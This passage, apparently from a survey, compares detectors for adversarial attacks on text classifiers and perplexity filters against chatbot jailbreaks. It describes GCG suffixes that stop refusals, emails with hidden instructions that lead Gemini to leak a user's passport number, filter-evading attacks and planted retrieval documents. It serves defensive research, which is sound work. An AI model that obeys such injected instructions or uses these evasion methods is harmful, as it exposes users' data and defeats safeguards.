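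*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) connects this approach to density estimation. Its detector hides each word in turn, has a masked language model such as BERT fill the gap, and counts how many of the completed texts the classifier gives a different label. The idea is that filling the gap moves an altered text back towards normal language but leaves a normal text roughly where it was. The language model serves as a model of normal text without computing the probability of the whole input. A faster version uses gradients to skip words that matter little to the classifier.

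### RTD-Guard

*RTD-Guard*, from March 2026, chooses words by how well they fit their context. Its detector, also called RTD-Guard, relies on replaced token detection (RTD), the task used to train the language model ELECTRA. During training, a small generator hides about 15 percent of the tokens in a text and proposes plausible replacements. A second network, the discriminator, then classifies each token as original or replaced.

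The discriminator has in effect already practised spotting substitutions, and RTD-Guard uses it without further training:

1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. The classifier rates the text before and after masking.
4. RTD-Guard computes the same squared change in confidence as GradMask and flags the text if it exceeds 0.09.

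Suppose the classifier rates a review negative with 0.95 confidence, and masking lowers this to 0.55. The score is (0.95 − 0.55)², or 0.16, so RTD-Guard flags the review even though the label is still negative. If the confidence had fallen only to 0.70, the score would have been 0.0625 and the review would have passed.

One of the paper's examples is a technology story about an email scam aimed at a police fraud squad. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier labelled the story as world news with a confidence of 0.54. After masking, the classifier labelled it as technology with a confidence of 0.96. Its confidence in world news was then at most 0.04, so the score was at least 0.25.

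RTD-Guard does not have to find every altered word. In one example, an attack changed eleven words in an Olympic cycling report, turning "time trial" into "time experiments" and "gold medal" into "gold decorating". Masking five tokens was enough to bring the confidence in "sports" back to 0.98.

Because the score is squared, a rise in confidence increases it as much as an equal fall. Suppose a failed attack lowers the confidence in the correct label from 0.99 to 0.60, and masking raises it to 0.98. The score is 0.144, and RTD-Guard flags the text. FGWS would give the same change a negative score and not flag the text.

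The discriminator is also related to the likelihood ratio, because a network trained to separate two kinds of example learns, in the ideal case, the ratio of their probabilities. ELECTRA's rating is therefore similar to the ratio *q*/*p* for a single word, with the generator in place of the attacker. This makes it particularly well suited to detecting BAE, which, like the generator, takes its substitutes from a masked language model. Its good results against BAE are impressive next to those of FGWS, but they may be weak evidence of how well it detects fluent substitutions from other sources.

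How RTD-Guard neutralises the words it finds makes little difference to its performance. On AG-News, its AUC stayed between 0.963 and 0.984 for all four attacks, whether it masked the words, deleted them, marked them as unknown or replaced them with a language model's suggestions.

The choice of which words to hide matters more. GradMask's false alarms increase sharply when it hides more words, because the words with the largest gradients in a normal review are often the ones that express the opinion. The discriminator tends to pick names and rare terms in normal texts, and hiding these rarely changes the label.

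### The 2026 comparison

*RTD-Guard* reran the benchmark with BERT as the victim and seven detectors. Each cell gives the AUC on AG-News, then on IMDB.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TextFooler-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.886 / 0.751 | 0.869 / 0.695 | 0.663 / 0.650 | 0.659 / 0.685 |
| FGWS | 0.842 / 0.873 | 0.910 / 0.908 | 0.716 / 0.709 | 0.729 / 0.784 |
| Plain Gaussian | 0.935 / 0.944 | 0.918 / 0.923 | 0.912 / 0.936 | 0.908 / 0.958 |
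| GradMask | 0.964 / 0.960 | 0.956 / 0.956 | 0.945 / 0.952 | 0.937 / 0.959 |
| RDE | 0.971 / 0.966 | 0.956 / 0.945 | 0.953 / 0.956 | 0.954 / 0.980 |
| WDR | 0.972 / 0.959 | 0.969 / 0.953 | 0.958 / 0.957 | 0.963 / 0.968 |
| RTD-Guard | 0.984 / 0.983 | 0.983 / 0.980 | 0.978 / 0.981 | 0.975 / 0.965 |

RTD-Guard has the highest AUC in every column except TextFooler-adjusted on IMDB, where RDE leads it by 0.980 to 0.965 and WDR is also slightly ahead. This attack's close synonyms probably give the discriminator little to detect, whereas RDE responds more to the decision boundary than to the wording. A larger discriminator did not help here. The smallest ELECTRA (14 million parameters) reached 0.967, and the largest (335 million) reached 0.965.

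RTD-Guard's improvement over RDE is clearest for PWWS attacks. On IMDB, at a false positive rate of 10 percent, RTD-Guard caught 98.1 percent of them, compared with 88.2 percent for RDE. RTD-Guard also did well on Yelp, with AUCs of 0.983 to 0.989. The plain Gaussian again did badly there, with AUCs of 0.651 to 0.663, and even FGWS beat it.

The comparison gives true positive rates only at a 10 percent false positive rate, so it does not show which detector is best at the much lower false positive rates needed when attacks are rare.

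### Hidden words and unstable features

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* combines the word-level approach with feature vectors. Its detector ranks the words by gradient, hides the top 20 one at a time, and measures how far the text's representation moves each time. A small neural network, trained on normal and altered texts, then uses the pattern of movements to classify the text as normal or altered.

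Hiding a word moved the representations of altered texts about twice as far as those of normal texts, an average of 0.028 against 0.014. The ratio was almost the same when the researchers hid words at random, so much of the instability comes from the altered text as a whole, as one would expect if it lies near a decision boundary. Using gradients to choose the words still improved detection. For attacks on RoBERTa with AG-News in which BERT proposed the substitutes, detection accuracy was 71.7 percent with random words and 84.5 percent with gradients.

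*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* also tests whether finding the altered words goes together with detecting the attack. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90 on AG-News and 0.72 on Yelp, but only 0.26 on IMDB, which is not statistically significant. This partly supports the explanation in *RTD-Guard* that detectors work because they locate the substitutions. In a long review, other signs of instability may be just as useful.

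The tests compared GPS with two other detectors: TextShield, which also uses gradients, and one that measures how steeply the classifier's loss rises around a text. With gradient ranking, GPS outperformed both in all six tests on misspellings. In each of the six tests on BERT's substitutes, at least one of them outperformed GPS, by between 0.1 and 7.4 percentage points. GPS also performed worse when it was trained on a different attack from the one it was tested on. After training on misspellings, its F1 was 94.3 percent on misspellings and 64.9 percent on BERT's substitutes.

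### Access, attack examples and running time

The table compares what each detector needs. The number of classifier runs includes the one that produces the label. The times are for 2,444 AG-News texts in the 2026 comparison, which did not include GPS.

| Detector | Access | Attack examples | Classifier runs per text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | Confidence scores | None | 2 | 35.3 s |
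| Plain Gaussian | Feature vectors, training texts | None | 1 | 40.6 s |
| RDE | Feature vectors, training texts | None | 1 | 63.9 s |
| FGWS | Confidence scores, word frequencies | For tuning | 2 | 78.3 s |
| Perplexity | None | None | 1 | 123.1 s |
| GradMask | Gradients | None | 2, plus a gradient | 168.3 s |
| WDR | Confidence scores | For training | 1, plus 1 per word | 384.1 s |
| GPS | Internal representations, gradients | For training | 21, plus a gradient | not timed |

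RTD-Guard is the most practical of these detectors for a customer who can see only a classifier's confidence scores. Such a customer cannot use RDE, and perplexity detects far fewer attacks. WDR also works from confidence scores, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the corresponding probabilities. But WDR needs attack examples, and a customer who pays for each query would pay for about 160 extra queries on a typical IMDB review.

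BERT took 8.9 seconds to classify the 2,444 texts once. WDR took 43 times as long, which fits the median length of 44 words. GradMask took 19 times as long as plain classification, even though it needs only one gradient and one extra run. A gradient usually takes about as long as two ordinary runs, so most of GradMask's time probably comes from its implementation, and a faster one could well change the order of the table.

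The detectors also give different information to a person reviewing an alarm. RDE shows only that a text is unusual for its label. A word-level detector can show which words it removed and how the classifier rated the text without them, and the reviewer can often see at once that a phrase like "hoax battalion leiter" is wrong. But the detector may also remove words the attack didn't change, as RTD-Guard did when it masked "chief" in the headline of that story.

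A detector can also use perplexity to flag individual words, since it is calculated from the surprisal of each token. But the most surprising word in a review may be an actor's name, and the only way to tell whether it affects the label is to run the classifier again.

### What the comparison leaves out

The 2026 comparison includes only one classifier and omits SST-2, the dataset on which most of the earlier detectors did worst. Short sentences could be a problem for RTD-Guard too. Five tokens are less than 4 percent of a median IMDB review but almost a third of a median SST-2 sentence. Masking that many could easily remove the only word that expresses an opinion in a normal sentence, which would change the classifier's confidence.

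RTD-Guard also needs a discriminator trained on the right language. The paper warns that it may fail on multilingual text.

A more serious gap is that all four attacks substitute words, which is what ELECTRA's discriminator learned to recognise. The paper's reasons for leaving out whole-sentence rewriting apply to older attacks, but language models can now paraphrase fluently. In a good paraphrase, every word may fit its context, so the discriminator might not flag the words that mislead the classifier. The wrong label might also depend on the sentence as a whole, in which case masking five tokens would not undo it.

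RDE does not depend on finding individual words, so it could still flag a paraphrase near the decision boundary, but it would probably miss one well inside the wrong class. The benchmark contains no paraphrases, so it can't show which detector would catch more of them.

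## Attackers who know the detector

The benchmarks use static attacks, which don't take any detector into account. These attacks stop as soon as the label changes, and a detector can do well by exploiting this. An attacker who learns of the detector can continue past that point, so high detection rates on static attacks overstate how secure a detector is.

*RTD-Guard* assumes that attacks often push a text just past the decision boundary, where a small change can undo them. Its three examples of altered news stories fit this assumption, since the classifier's confidence in the wrong label is only 0.54, 0.72 and 0.63. The paper doesn't test any attacker who knows about the detector or aims for a more confident error.

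### Ten detectors for images

Image researchers ran into this problem earlier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten recent detectors and found that attackers who knew about them could defeat every one. Six were much weaker than their designers had believed, even against a strong attack that ignored the detector. Against fully informed attackers, five gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

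The closest relative of RDE among the ten estimates the density of an image's final hidden features among training images with the predicted label. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, it failed even against attacks that made no effort to evade it, because 80 percent of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals. It did better on MNIST's handwritten digits, where informed attackers could still evade it but had to change the images almost twice as much, enough for people to begin to notice. Keeping the detector's exact fit secret did not help, because an attacker with only 5 percent of the training data, none of it shared with the defender, did just as well.

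Carlini and Wagner also show that testing a detector against a weak informed attack can make it look more robust than it is. One of the ten detectors randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the output varies. It still detected 60 percent of the images from their first informed attack, but a better attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. They recommend that anyone who proposes a detector show that informed attackers fail and report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

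Text may be harder to attack than images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, trained a simple linear detector on the features of normal and altered texts. An attacker who knew about the detector could still cause errors, but the attack kept only a fraction of its original strength. The same kind of detector worked poorly on images. The text result is encouraging for detectors that use features, although a better attack on text might have done more damage.

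### Confident errors

Yoo and colleagues tested RDE against an attacker who knows that it relies on the classifier's features but has no access to the classifier's parameters. This attacker keeps altering the text after the label changes, until the classifier gives the wrong label a probability above 90 percent. The attacker never consults the detector, so this is a mild form of adaptation. Someone who had never heard of RDE might do the same, for instance to avoid human review when the operator sends uncertain cases to a person.

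A confident error is harder for RDE to detect because of where it lies. With two classes, the classifier's confidence in a label is

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

where *s* is a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, and equals 0 at the decision boundary. An altered text that has barely crossed the boundary, with a confidence of 55 percent, has an *s* of 0.2. At 90 percent *s* is 2.2, and at 99 percent it is 4.6. Raising *s* moves the altered text out of the sparse gap between the classes and towards the bulk of the wrong class, where RDE assigns a higher density. *Adaptive Attack Detection in Text Classification* (2023) describes the worst case for density estimation as a pocket inside the wrong class's region, far from the boundary.

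The table shows each detector's AUC on IMDB, first for the static attack and then for the attack that requires 90 percent confidence.

| Detector | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, RoBERTa | PWWS, BERT | PWWS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.769 / 0.790 | 0.784 / 0.844 | 0.717 / 0.737 | 0.761 / 0.817 |
| FGWS | 0.871 / 0.879 | 0.880 / 0.905 | 0.908 / 0.922 | 0.936 / 0.953 |
| Plain Gaussian | 0.945 / 0.930 | 0.940 / 0.904 | 0.924 / 0.907 | 0.933 / 0.901 |
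| RDE | 0.977 / 0.947 | 0.986 / 0.929 | 0.952 / 0.924 | 0.972 / 0.920 |

RDE's AUC falls in every column. The paper reports a drop of 5.0 points for TextFooler with RoBERTa, but the AUCs it gives differ by 5.7. The plain Gaussian's AUC falls by less, so RDE's lead over it shrinks by roughly half. Much of the improvement from kernel PCA and the robust covariance on IMDB seems to have come from recognising texts near the boundary better.

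RDE still does well in absolute terms, perhaps because an *s* of 2.2 is less than half the *s* of a review that the classifier labels with 99 percent confidence. Also, *s* describes only one direction among 768, and an altered text may remain unusual in others.

IMDB may be a favourable case, however. Yin and colleagues also tested RDE on Yelp, where the reviews are about as long, and its AUC against equally confident TextFooler errors was only 0.827. They conclude the problem is more severe than Yoo and colleagues reported. The IMDB results are also only AUCs, so they do not show how many confident errors RDE would catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

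Perplexity and FGWS improve in every column because the attacker has to change more words to make the classifier more confident. Each extra substitute adds to the text's surprisal and gives FGWS another rare word to replace. With TextFooler and RoBERTa, the average number of queries per review also rose from 625 to 786. For PWWS with RoBERTa, FGWS overtakes RDE, 0.953 to 0.920.

The improvement in FGWS also suggests that confident errors don't necessarily defeat word-level detectors. *RTD-Guard* might benefit from the extra clumsy words in the same way, but it masks only five tokens, which may not be enough to undo an error that depends on many more.

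### Combining features with fluency

An operator could respond by using both RDE and perplexity scores. Moving the text deeper into the wrong class makes RDE less likely to flag it, but the extra substitutions make perplexity more likely to. Yoo and colleagues did not test a combination, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A rough estimate is possible if the two scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width for normal and altered texts. If the separate AUCs are Φ(*a*) and Φ(*b*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the best combination has an AUC of

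Φ(√(*a*² + *b*²))

For TextFooler with RoBERTa, combining RDE's 0.929 with perplexity's 0.844 gives about 0.963, which would recover a little over half of what RDE lost. The true gain is probably smaller, because both detectors may score an eccentric but genuine review as unusual.

The operator also needs a rule for combining the scores that does not simply add up their false alarms. Yin and colleagues use Fisher's method in their own detector, ADDMU. It converts each score into a *p*-value, the share of normal texts that look at least as suspicious. If the scores are independent and the product of the two *p*-values is *k*, the combined *p*-value is

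*k* × (1 − ln *k*)

Suppose a review has a *p*-value of 0.08 on both RDE and perplexity. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, neither detector alone would flag it, but the combination would, because the combined *p*-value is 0.039. If the scores are not independent, the operator can still use this formula to rank texts, but should set the threshold from a sample of normal texts.

ADDMU combines two measures of how unstable the classifier's output is. The first is how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off, and the second is how much confidence the classifier loses on average when random words are hidden. Compared with the earlier detectors, ADDMU raised the AUC by 3.6 points on ordinary attacks and by 6.0 points on confident errors. In most of the tests, it needed 110 classifier runs per text. However, the confident errors were not designed to evade ADDMU,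 and its first measure resembles the image detector that Carlini and Wagner eventually defeated.

An attacker who knows about both RDE and perplexity has to produce a text that the classifier confidently mislabels, that has low perplexity under a language model, and that keeps its original meaning for a reader. These aims conflict in word substitution, because raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label takes more substitutions, and each one may introduce an awkward word. Stricter limits on similarity and grammar were enough on their own to make TextFooler fail on most IMDB reviews. But an attacker who can choose which reviews to submit can still use the few that succeed.

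The benchmark already contains fluent texts from BAE that are only marginally misclassified, and the new test adds clumsily worded texts that are confidently misclassified. RDE detects the fluent texts well, and perplexity is at least more useful against the clumsy ones. Neither test includes texts that are both fluent and confidently misclassified, which an attacker who knew about both detectors would want.

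### Fine-tuning on earlier attacks

Yoo and colleagues propose changing the classifier instead. They train it for five steps to be as uncertain as possible about 80 adversarial texts from earlier static attacks. This is meant to move such texts back towards the decision boundary, away from the normal examples of either class. With this training, RoBERTa's accuracy on its original task went from 95.1 to 95.2 percent.

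RDE+ is RDE applied to the adjusted features. On confident errors from TextFooler, its AUC was 0.956 with BERT and 0.945 with RoBERTa. On those from PWWS, it was 0.942 and 0.945. RDE+ thus recovered between 28 and 64 percent of the loss. The training used none of the stronger attacks, so what the classifier learned from marginal errors carried over to confident ones.

RDE+ needs examples of attacks, so it loses one of RDE's main advantages. The examples came from the static form of the attack, and the next attacker may use a method the defender has not seen. Yoo and colleagues also do not report new attacks against the adjusted classifier. Results on images again give reason for caution. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector made by training a classifier to recognise adversarial images as a separate class. It caught 98.5 percent of attacks not designed to evade it, but attackers who knew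 about it defeated it every time with only about 10 percent more change to the image.

### Full access and the cost of evasion

Yoo and colleagues concede that an attacker with full access to the model's parameters can easily evade RDE, but they argue that doing so lowers the quality of the text. To approximate such an attacker, they produced texts that the classifier assigned completely to the wrong class. These texts evaded RDE, but they had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals. The researchers conclude that a person, or a detector that does not use the classifier's features, could catch them.

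This experiment measures how much a text must be changed to cause an extremely confident error, which may differ from how much it must be changed to evade RDE. An attacker with full access could target RDE's score directly and might evade it with fewer changes.

At 90 percent confidence, the text seems to get only slightly worse. The judges recruited by Yin and colleagues found almost no further loss of meaning, and the measure of added grammatical errors on Yelp rose only from 1.209 to 1.233.

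Higher perplexity does not necessarily mean that people will notice a change. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The misspelling preserves the meaning but has by far the highest perplexity. A perplexity detector could still use that score, but it is a poor guide to what a human reader would find suspicious.

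How much an attacker must give up to evade the detector also depends on how they write the altered text. Swapping words still tends to produce awkward text. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge the output of five attacks that use only the classifier's label and are limited to a small number of queries. GPT-4o rated at most 38 percent of the altered film reviews as fluent.

Attacks can produce much more natural text when a language model writes it. *Q-FAKER* (2025) generates adversarial text this way and reports that its perplexity is notably lower than that of other attacks and that human judges found it natural. In *TF-Attack* (2024), crowd workers rated the fluency of altered film reviews within 0.3 points of the originals. The workers correctly classified 87 percent of the altered IMDB reviews and 93 percent of the originals.

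These results make the argument from bad writing much weaker than it was in 2022. An attacker with a good language model can probably avoid most of the grammatical errors and odd words that a fluency score would detect. Preserving the meaning is a separate problem. If a rewritten review reads well and the classifier is certain that it is negative, it may have become a negative review. The drop from 93 to 87 percent suggests that some texts do change meaning, or at least become less clear. Neither study reports how RDE would score its texts, so the difficulty of evading a feature detector with fluent prose remains unmeasured.

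### Deliberate false alarms

An attacker can also make a detector useless by setting it off. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) altered texts so that the detector would report an attack while the classifier still gave the right label. Rusert imagines a website where human moderators check every flagged post. If they keep finding nothing wrong, they lose time and may stop trusting the detector.

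Rusert tested two word-level detectors, FGWS and WDR, and a third, UAPAD. UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance, prepared in advance for each classifier, to every text and flags the text if the label changes. Like RDE, it relies on altered texts lying close to the decision boundary.

The table shows the false positive rate, the share of non-adversarial texts that the detector wrongly flags, before and after the alterations. Each figure is an average over three classifiers.

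| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 13% / 39% | 17% / 65% | 13% / 58% |
| IMDB | 14% / 34% | 11% / 82% | 23% / 44% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 34% / 88% | 16% / 86% | 25% / 74% |
| SST-2 | 37% / 92% | 26% / 85% | 33% / 74% |

These rates are calculated from the accuracies in the paper. Its table of false positive rates appears to list the increases in those rates instead. For FGWS on AG-News with ALBERT, another relative of BERT, the table lists 50.4 percent, but elsewhere the paper reports 685 false alarms in about 1,000 texts.

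On average across the datasets, the attack lowered the detectors' accuracy on normal texts by 38.7 points for WDR, 62.3 for FGWS and 39.0 for UAPAD. The classifiers became slightly more accurate because the attack rejects changes that make them misclassify a text. In one film review, changing "feel fresh" to "feel more fresh" made WDR flag the review as adversarial.

Whether such an alarm is false depends on the detector's purpose. A company that wants to summarise only genuine reviews might be glad to discard the text, because someone has altered it. The same alarm wastes the time of a moderator who only needs to know whether the classifier's label is right.

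Three annotators saw each text with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, and judged whether an attack had taken place. The majority judgment matched the detector's verdict on 41 percent of the RedHerring texts, compared with 67 percent of texts altered by PWWS and 87 percent of unaltered ones. The sample was small, with 40 texts of each kind, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

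The damage also depends on how many such texts arrive. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 news items are deliberate provocations and FGWS performs as it did on AG-News. It would flag about 650 of them, but also about 16,500 normal items, so moderators would hardly notice the extra alarms. A false positive rate of 0.1 percent would produce only about 100 ordinary false alarms, and even a few hundred deliberate ones would make up most of the queue. A stricter threshold would make the detector harder to trigger, but Rusert did not measure by how much.

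The RedHerring attack works partly by exploiting human review, so such review is not much of a remedy. Rusert instead proposes ignoring an alarm when the classifier's confidence exceeds about 0.9. For FGWS on AG-News, this raised the share of RedHerring texts that passed without an alarm from 34.9 to 82.6 percent, but lowered the share of PWWS attacks detected from 96.8 to 88.9 percent.

That small loss comes from a static attack, which usually leaves the classifier unsure. In the test by Yoo and colleagues, the attacker produces only errors that the classifier makes with more than 90 percent confidence. A confidence check at 0.9 would cancel every alarm on those texts, however good the detector is. Retraining the detector on RedHerring texts is not a sufficient alternative, since it raised WDR's accuracy on new RedHerring texts by only 5 to 9 points and left it below 17 percent.

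Rusert did not test any density detector. A perplexity detector should be easy to set off, since a single extra letter can raise perplexity several times over without changing the label. The confidence check would help with these alarms, because the classifier would often remain confident. RDE may also be easy to set off, with reviews that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close to the boundary. The check would help less with those, because the classifier's confidence in them is low.

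## Perplexity filters for chatbot prompts

An attack that alters a review must preserve the review's meaning to succeed, but a chatbot jailbreak has no original text to stay close to and can contain anything that fits into the model's input. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people do not check what goes into a chatbot, so attackers also gain little by hiding their changes. They therefore propose limiting attackers in experiments by their computing budget instead of by how much text they change.

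GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automated attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses this freedom. It adds a string of about 20 tokens to a harmful request, searching for ones that stop the chatbot from refusing. The search doesn't reward grammar or sense, so the result is usually a jumble of word pieces, punctuation and scraps of code. These strings are much closer to random typing than altered reviews are, and a threshold on probability alone is the best test for random typing.

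### Perplexity and length

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Except for some prompts in which the search had not yet changed its starting string, every GCG prompt had a perplexity above 200, and most were above 1,000. Averaging over the whole prompt does little to hide the adversarial tokens because the harmful requests are short. For example, if a 15-token request averages 4 nats per token and the 20 added tokens average 9, the whole prompt averages 6.9 nats, a perplexity of about 950.

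Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of them were very short, whereas a GCG prompt contains a complete request plus the added string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a set of decision trees on two numbers, a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. On test prompts, this raised the F2 score from 87.2 percent for the best single threshold to 94.2 percent. F2 resembles F1 but gives more weight to catching attacks:

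F2 = 5 × TP / (5 × TP + 4 × FN + FP)

The decision trees caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts and none of 23 handwritten jailbreaks. The F2 score is calculated from the numbers of attacks caught, attacks missed and false alarms. The published scores were 94.2 percent with the handwritten jailbreaks and 99.1 percent without them, and only a count of one false alarm produces both. The test included about 26,000 ordinary prompts, so the false positive rate was around 0.004 percent.

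The same arithmetic suggests that the single perplexity threshold of 1,000 wrongly flagged roughly 20 to 80 of those prompts, or at most 0.3 percent. But if one prompt in a thousand were a GCG attack, there would be about one to three false alarms for every attack caught. At that rate, about 96 percent of alarms would be correct if the filter also used prompt length.

These rates would probably be worse on a real chatbot. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely, and most of the ordinary prompts came from collections of instructions and reading-comprehension questions. Only about 7,000 came from people's conversations with GPT-4. The decision trees were also trained on examples of GCG, so this filter lacks the usual advantage of density detectors, which is that they need only normal text for training.

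The handwritten jailbreaks had perplexities like those of ordinary prompts. Alon and Kamfonas were clear that their method does not detect them.

### Scoring a prompt in windows

Dilution matters more when the surrounding text is longer. Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens averaging 3 nats each, followed by 10 inserted tokens averaging 9. The average over the whole prompt is

(90 × 3 + 10 × 9) / 100 = 3.6 nats

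which corresponds to a perplexity of 37, compared with 20 for the ordinary part alone. A filter that scores each block of ten tokens separately gives the last block 9 nats, a perplexity of about 8,100. This is windowed perplexity, with the highest block as the prompt's score.

Averaging over fewer tokens adds noise, but it increases the inserted string's effect on the average much more. If single-token surprise has a standard deviation of 3 nats and tokens are independent, the string raises the whole-prompt average by 2 of its standard deviations and the last block's average by 6.3 of its own.

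Long prompts are more likely to be wrongly flagged because they contain more blocks that could exceed the threshold. If each normal block has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it, the filter wrongly flags about 1 percent of normal 100-token prompts and almost 10 percent of normal 1,000-token prompts. The operator could raise the threshold for longer prompts, but the filter would then detect fewer attacks.

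Jain and colleagues tested both versions on five open chatbots, most with about 7 billion parameters, computing perplexity from each chatbot's own token probabilities. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. For the windowed version, they used the highest perplexity of any block in those requests. All the plain requests pass by design, because the chatbot is supposed to refuse them itself and the filter only has to catch the added string that would prevent a refusal.

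The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt. The whole-prompt filter did too, except on one chatbot, where it missed 1 percent. However, both filters also flagged many ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of test prompts for chatbots:

| Chatbot | Flagged by whole-prompt filter | Flagged by windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
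| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Setting the threshold at the highest perplexity among AdvBench requests probably explains much of this. Those requests are short English instructions that resemble one another, so their highest perplexity may be low compared with that of ordinary chatbot prompts. A threshold based on ordinary prompts would let the operator choose the false positive rate directly. It seems the threshold could be raised without missing many GCG strings.

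Jain and colleagues call blocking one harmless prompt in ten untenable. They suggest that an operator could instead pass flagged prompts to another defence, such as a model that paraphrases them before they reach the chatbot. Paraphrasing tends to destroy a string of odd tokens but preserve an ordinary request, so paraphrasing a harmless prompt by mistake would inconvenience the user much less than refusing it.

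Jain and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the filter and searched for prompts that had low perplexity and still jailbroke the model. The whole-prompt filter missed these attacks almost every time, and about 20 percent got past the windowed filter. But the attacks worked no better than sending the harmful request alone, because the search could not achieve both aims. Jain and colleagues took this to suggest that text might be easier to defend than images, at least until better search methods appeared. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) later found that stronger attacks could succeed within a perplexity limit that passes 99.9 percent of real text. They said the earlier results had created a false sense of security.

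### Honest prompts that look strange

Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexities among short prompts that contained non-English words, mathematical expressions, program code, misspelled English or unusual symbols. A perplexity filter is therefore more likely to reject harmless prompts from programmers, people with poor spelling and people who write in less common languages than from people who write standard English prose.

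A low overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate on prompts that are not English prose. Suppose 95 percent of prompts are English prose and the filter wrongly flags 0.2 percent of them. If its overall false positive rate is 1 percent, it must wrongly flag about 16 percent of the remaining prompts. A person who always writes in one of the affected languages would have about one prompt in six refused, while most users would never notice the filter.

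Part of the problem comes from the choice of language model. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text, compared GPT-2 with GPT-Neo, a larger model trained on more varied text. GPT-2 did worse, particularly on multilingual text, and the paper attributes this to GPT-2's mostly English training data. A multilingual model should reduce such errors, but it would not help much with web addresses or product codes, which are hard for any model to predict.

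An operator could set separate thresholds for English prose, other natural languages and code. This would spread the false alarms more evenly, but a higher threshold for code would also catch fewer attacks there. Measuring the false positive rate for each group would be sensible either way.

### Instructions hidden in emails

A chatbot that can read a user's email also reads text written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions, which the chatbot may follow as if the user had given them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested perplexity as a way to detect such messages.

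In the experiment, a user asked Gemini to summarise an email containing an attack meant to make Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker. Three automated methods produced the attacks. Beam Search added tokens found by automated search, much as GCG does. Actor Critic and TAP used a language model to write readable instructions and revise them. The perplexity filter scored only the email because that was the only part the attacker controlled.

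At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the filter caught 75 percent of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75 percent of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the readable attacks on either model. Shi and colleagues tried several window lengths, and 20 tokens worked best on their data, twice the best length for Jain and colleagues. The best length probably depends on the length of the inserted string, which an operator cannot know in advance.

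These detection rates are rough. 68.75 percent is 11 out of 16, so the test on Pro may have used as few as 16 attacks. The normal sample was 1,000 spam emails without hidden instructions. Spam may well contain more odd wording and links than other mail. If so, a threshold based on it would be higher than necessary and catch fewer attacks.

None of these attacks was adapted to the filter. Gemini 1.5 was also an older model by the time the study appeared, and Shi and colleagues warn that their results for defences on Gemini 1.5 often conflict with those on Gemini 2.0. They recommend retesting with every new version.

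The perplexity filter looks much worse in their tests on Gemini 2.0, where the attacks used a calendar entry instead of an email. Without a defence, the best Beam Search attack obtained the passport number in 98.6 percent of test conversations. With the filter, again at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best attack succeeded in 97.8 percent.

Much of the contrast may come from the use of different measures. The Gemini 1.5 result is the share of attacks that the filter caught. The Gemini 2.0 result is how often the single best attack succeeded despite the filter. If a filter catches 12 of 16 attacks, an attacker who tries all of them still gets four past it, and one of these may work almost every time. The second measure better reflects the risk to an operator when attackers can keep trying.

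Shi and colleagues then ran the attacks against Gemini 2.0 with the filter in place. The best attack from each method succeeded in 62 to 75 percent of conversations. For Beam Search and TAP, this rate was lower than for the attacks prepared without the filter. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defence can make an attacker's search harder without making the system safe, so a test should include attacks prepared with and without the defence.

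Google trained the next version, Gemini 2.5, on examples of such attacks. Beam Search's success rate fell from 74.8 to 4.2 percent in the email test and from 98.6 percent to zero in the calendar test. TAP's readable instructions still succeeded in 53.6 percent of cases in the email test and 94.6 percent in the calendar test. A perplexity filter therefore adds little to a model like this, because the model already resists the attacks the filter can catch.

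### Perplexity on retrieved documents

Some chatbots retrieve documents from a collection before answering a question, and an attacker may be able to plant a document in that collection. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* showed with financial texts that planted documents can even have lower perplexity than genuine ones, which makes them look more normal to a perplexity filter.

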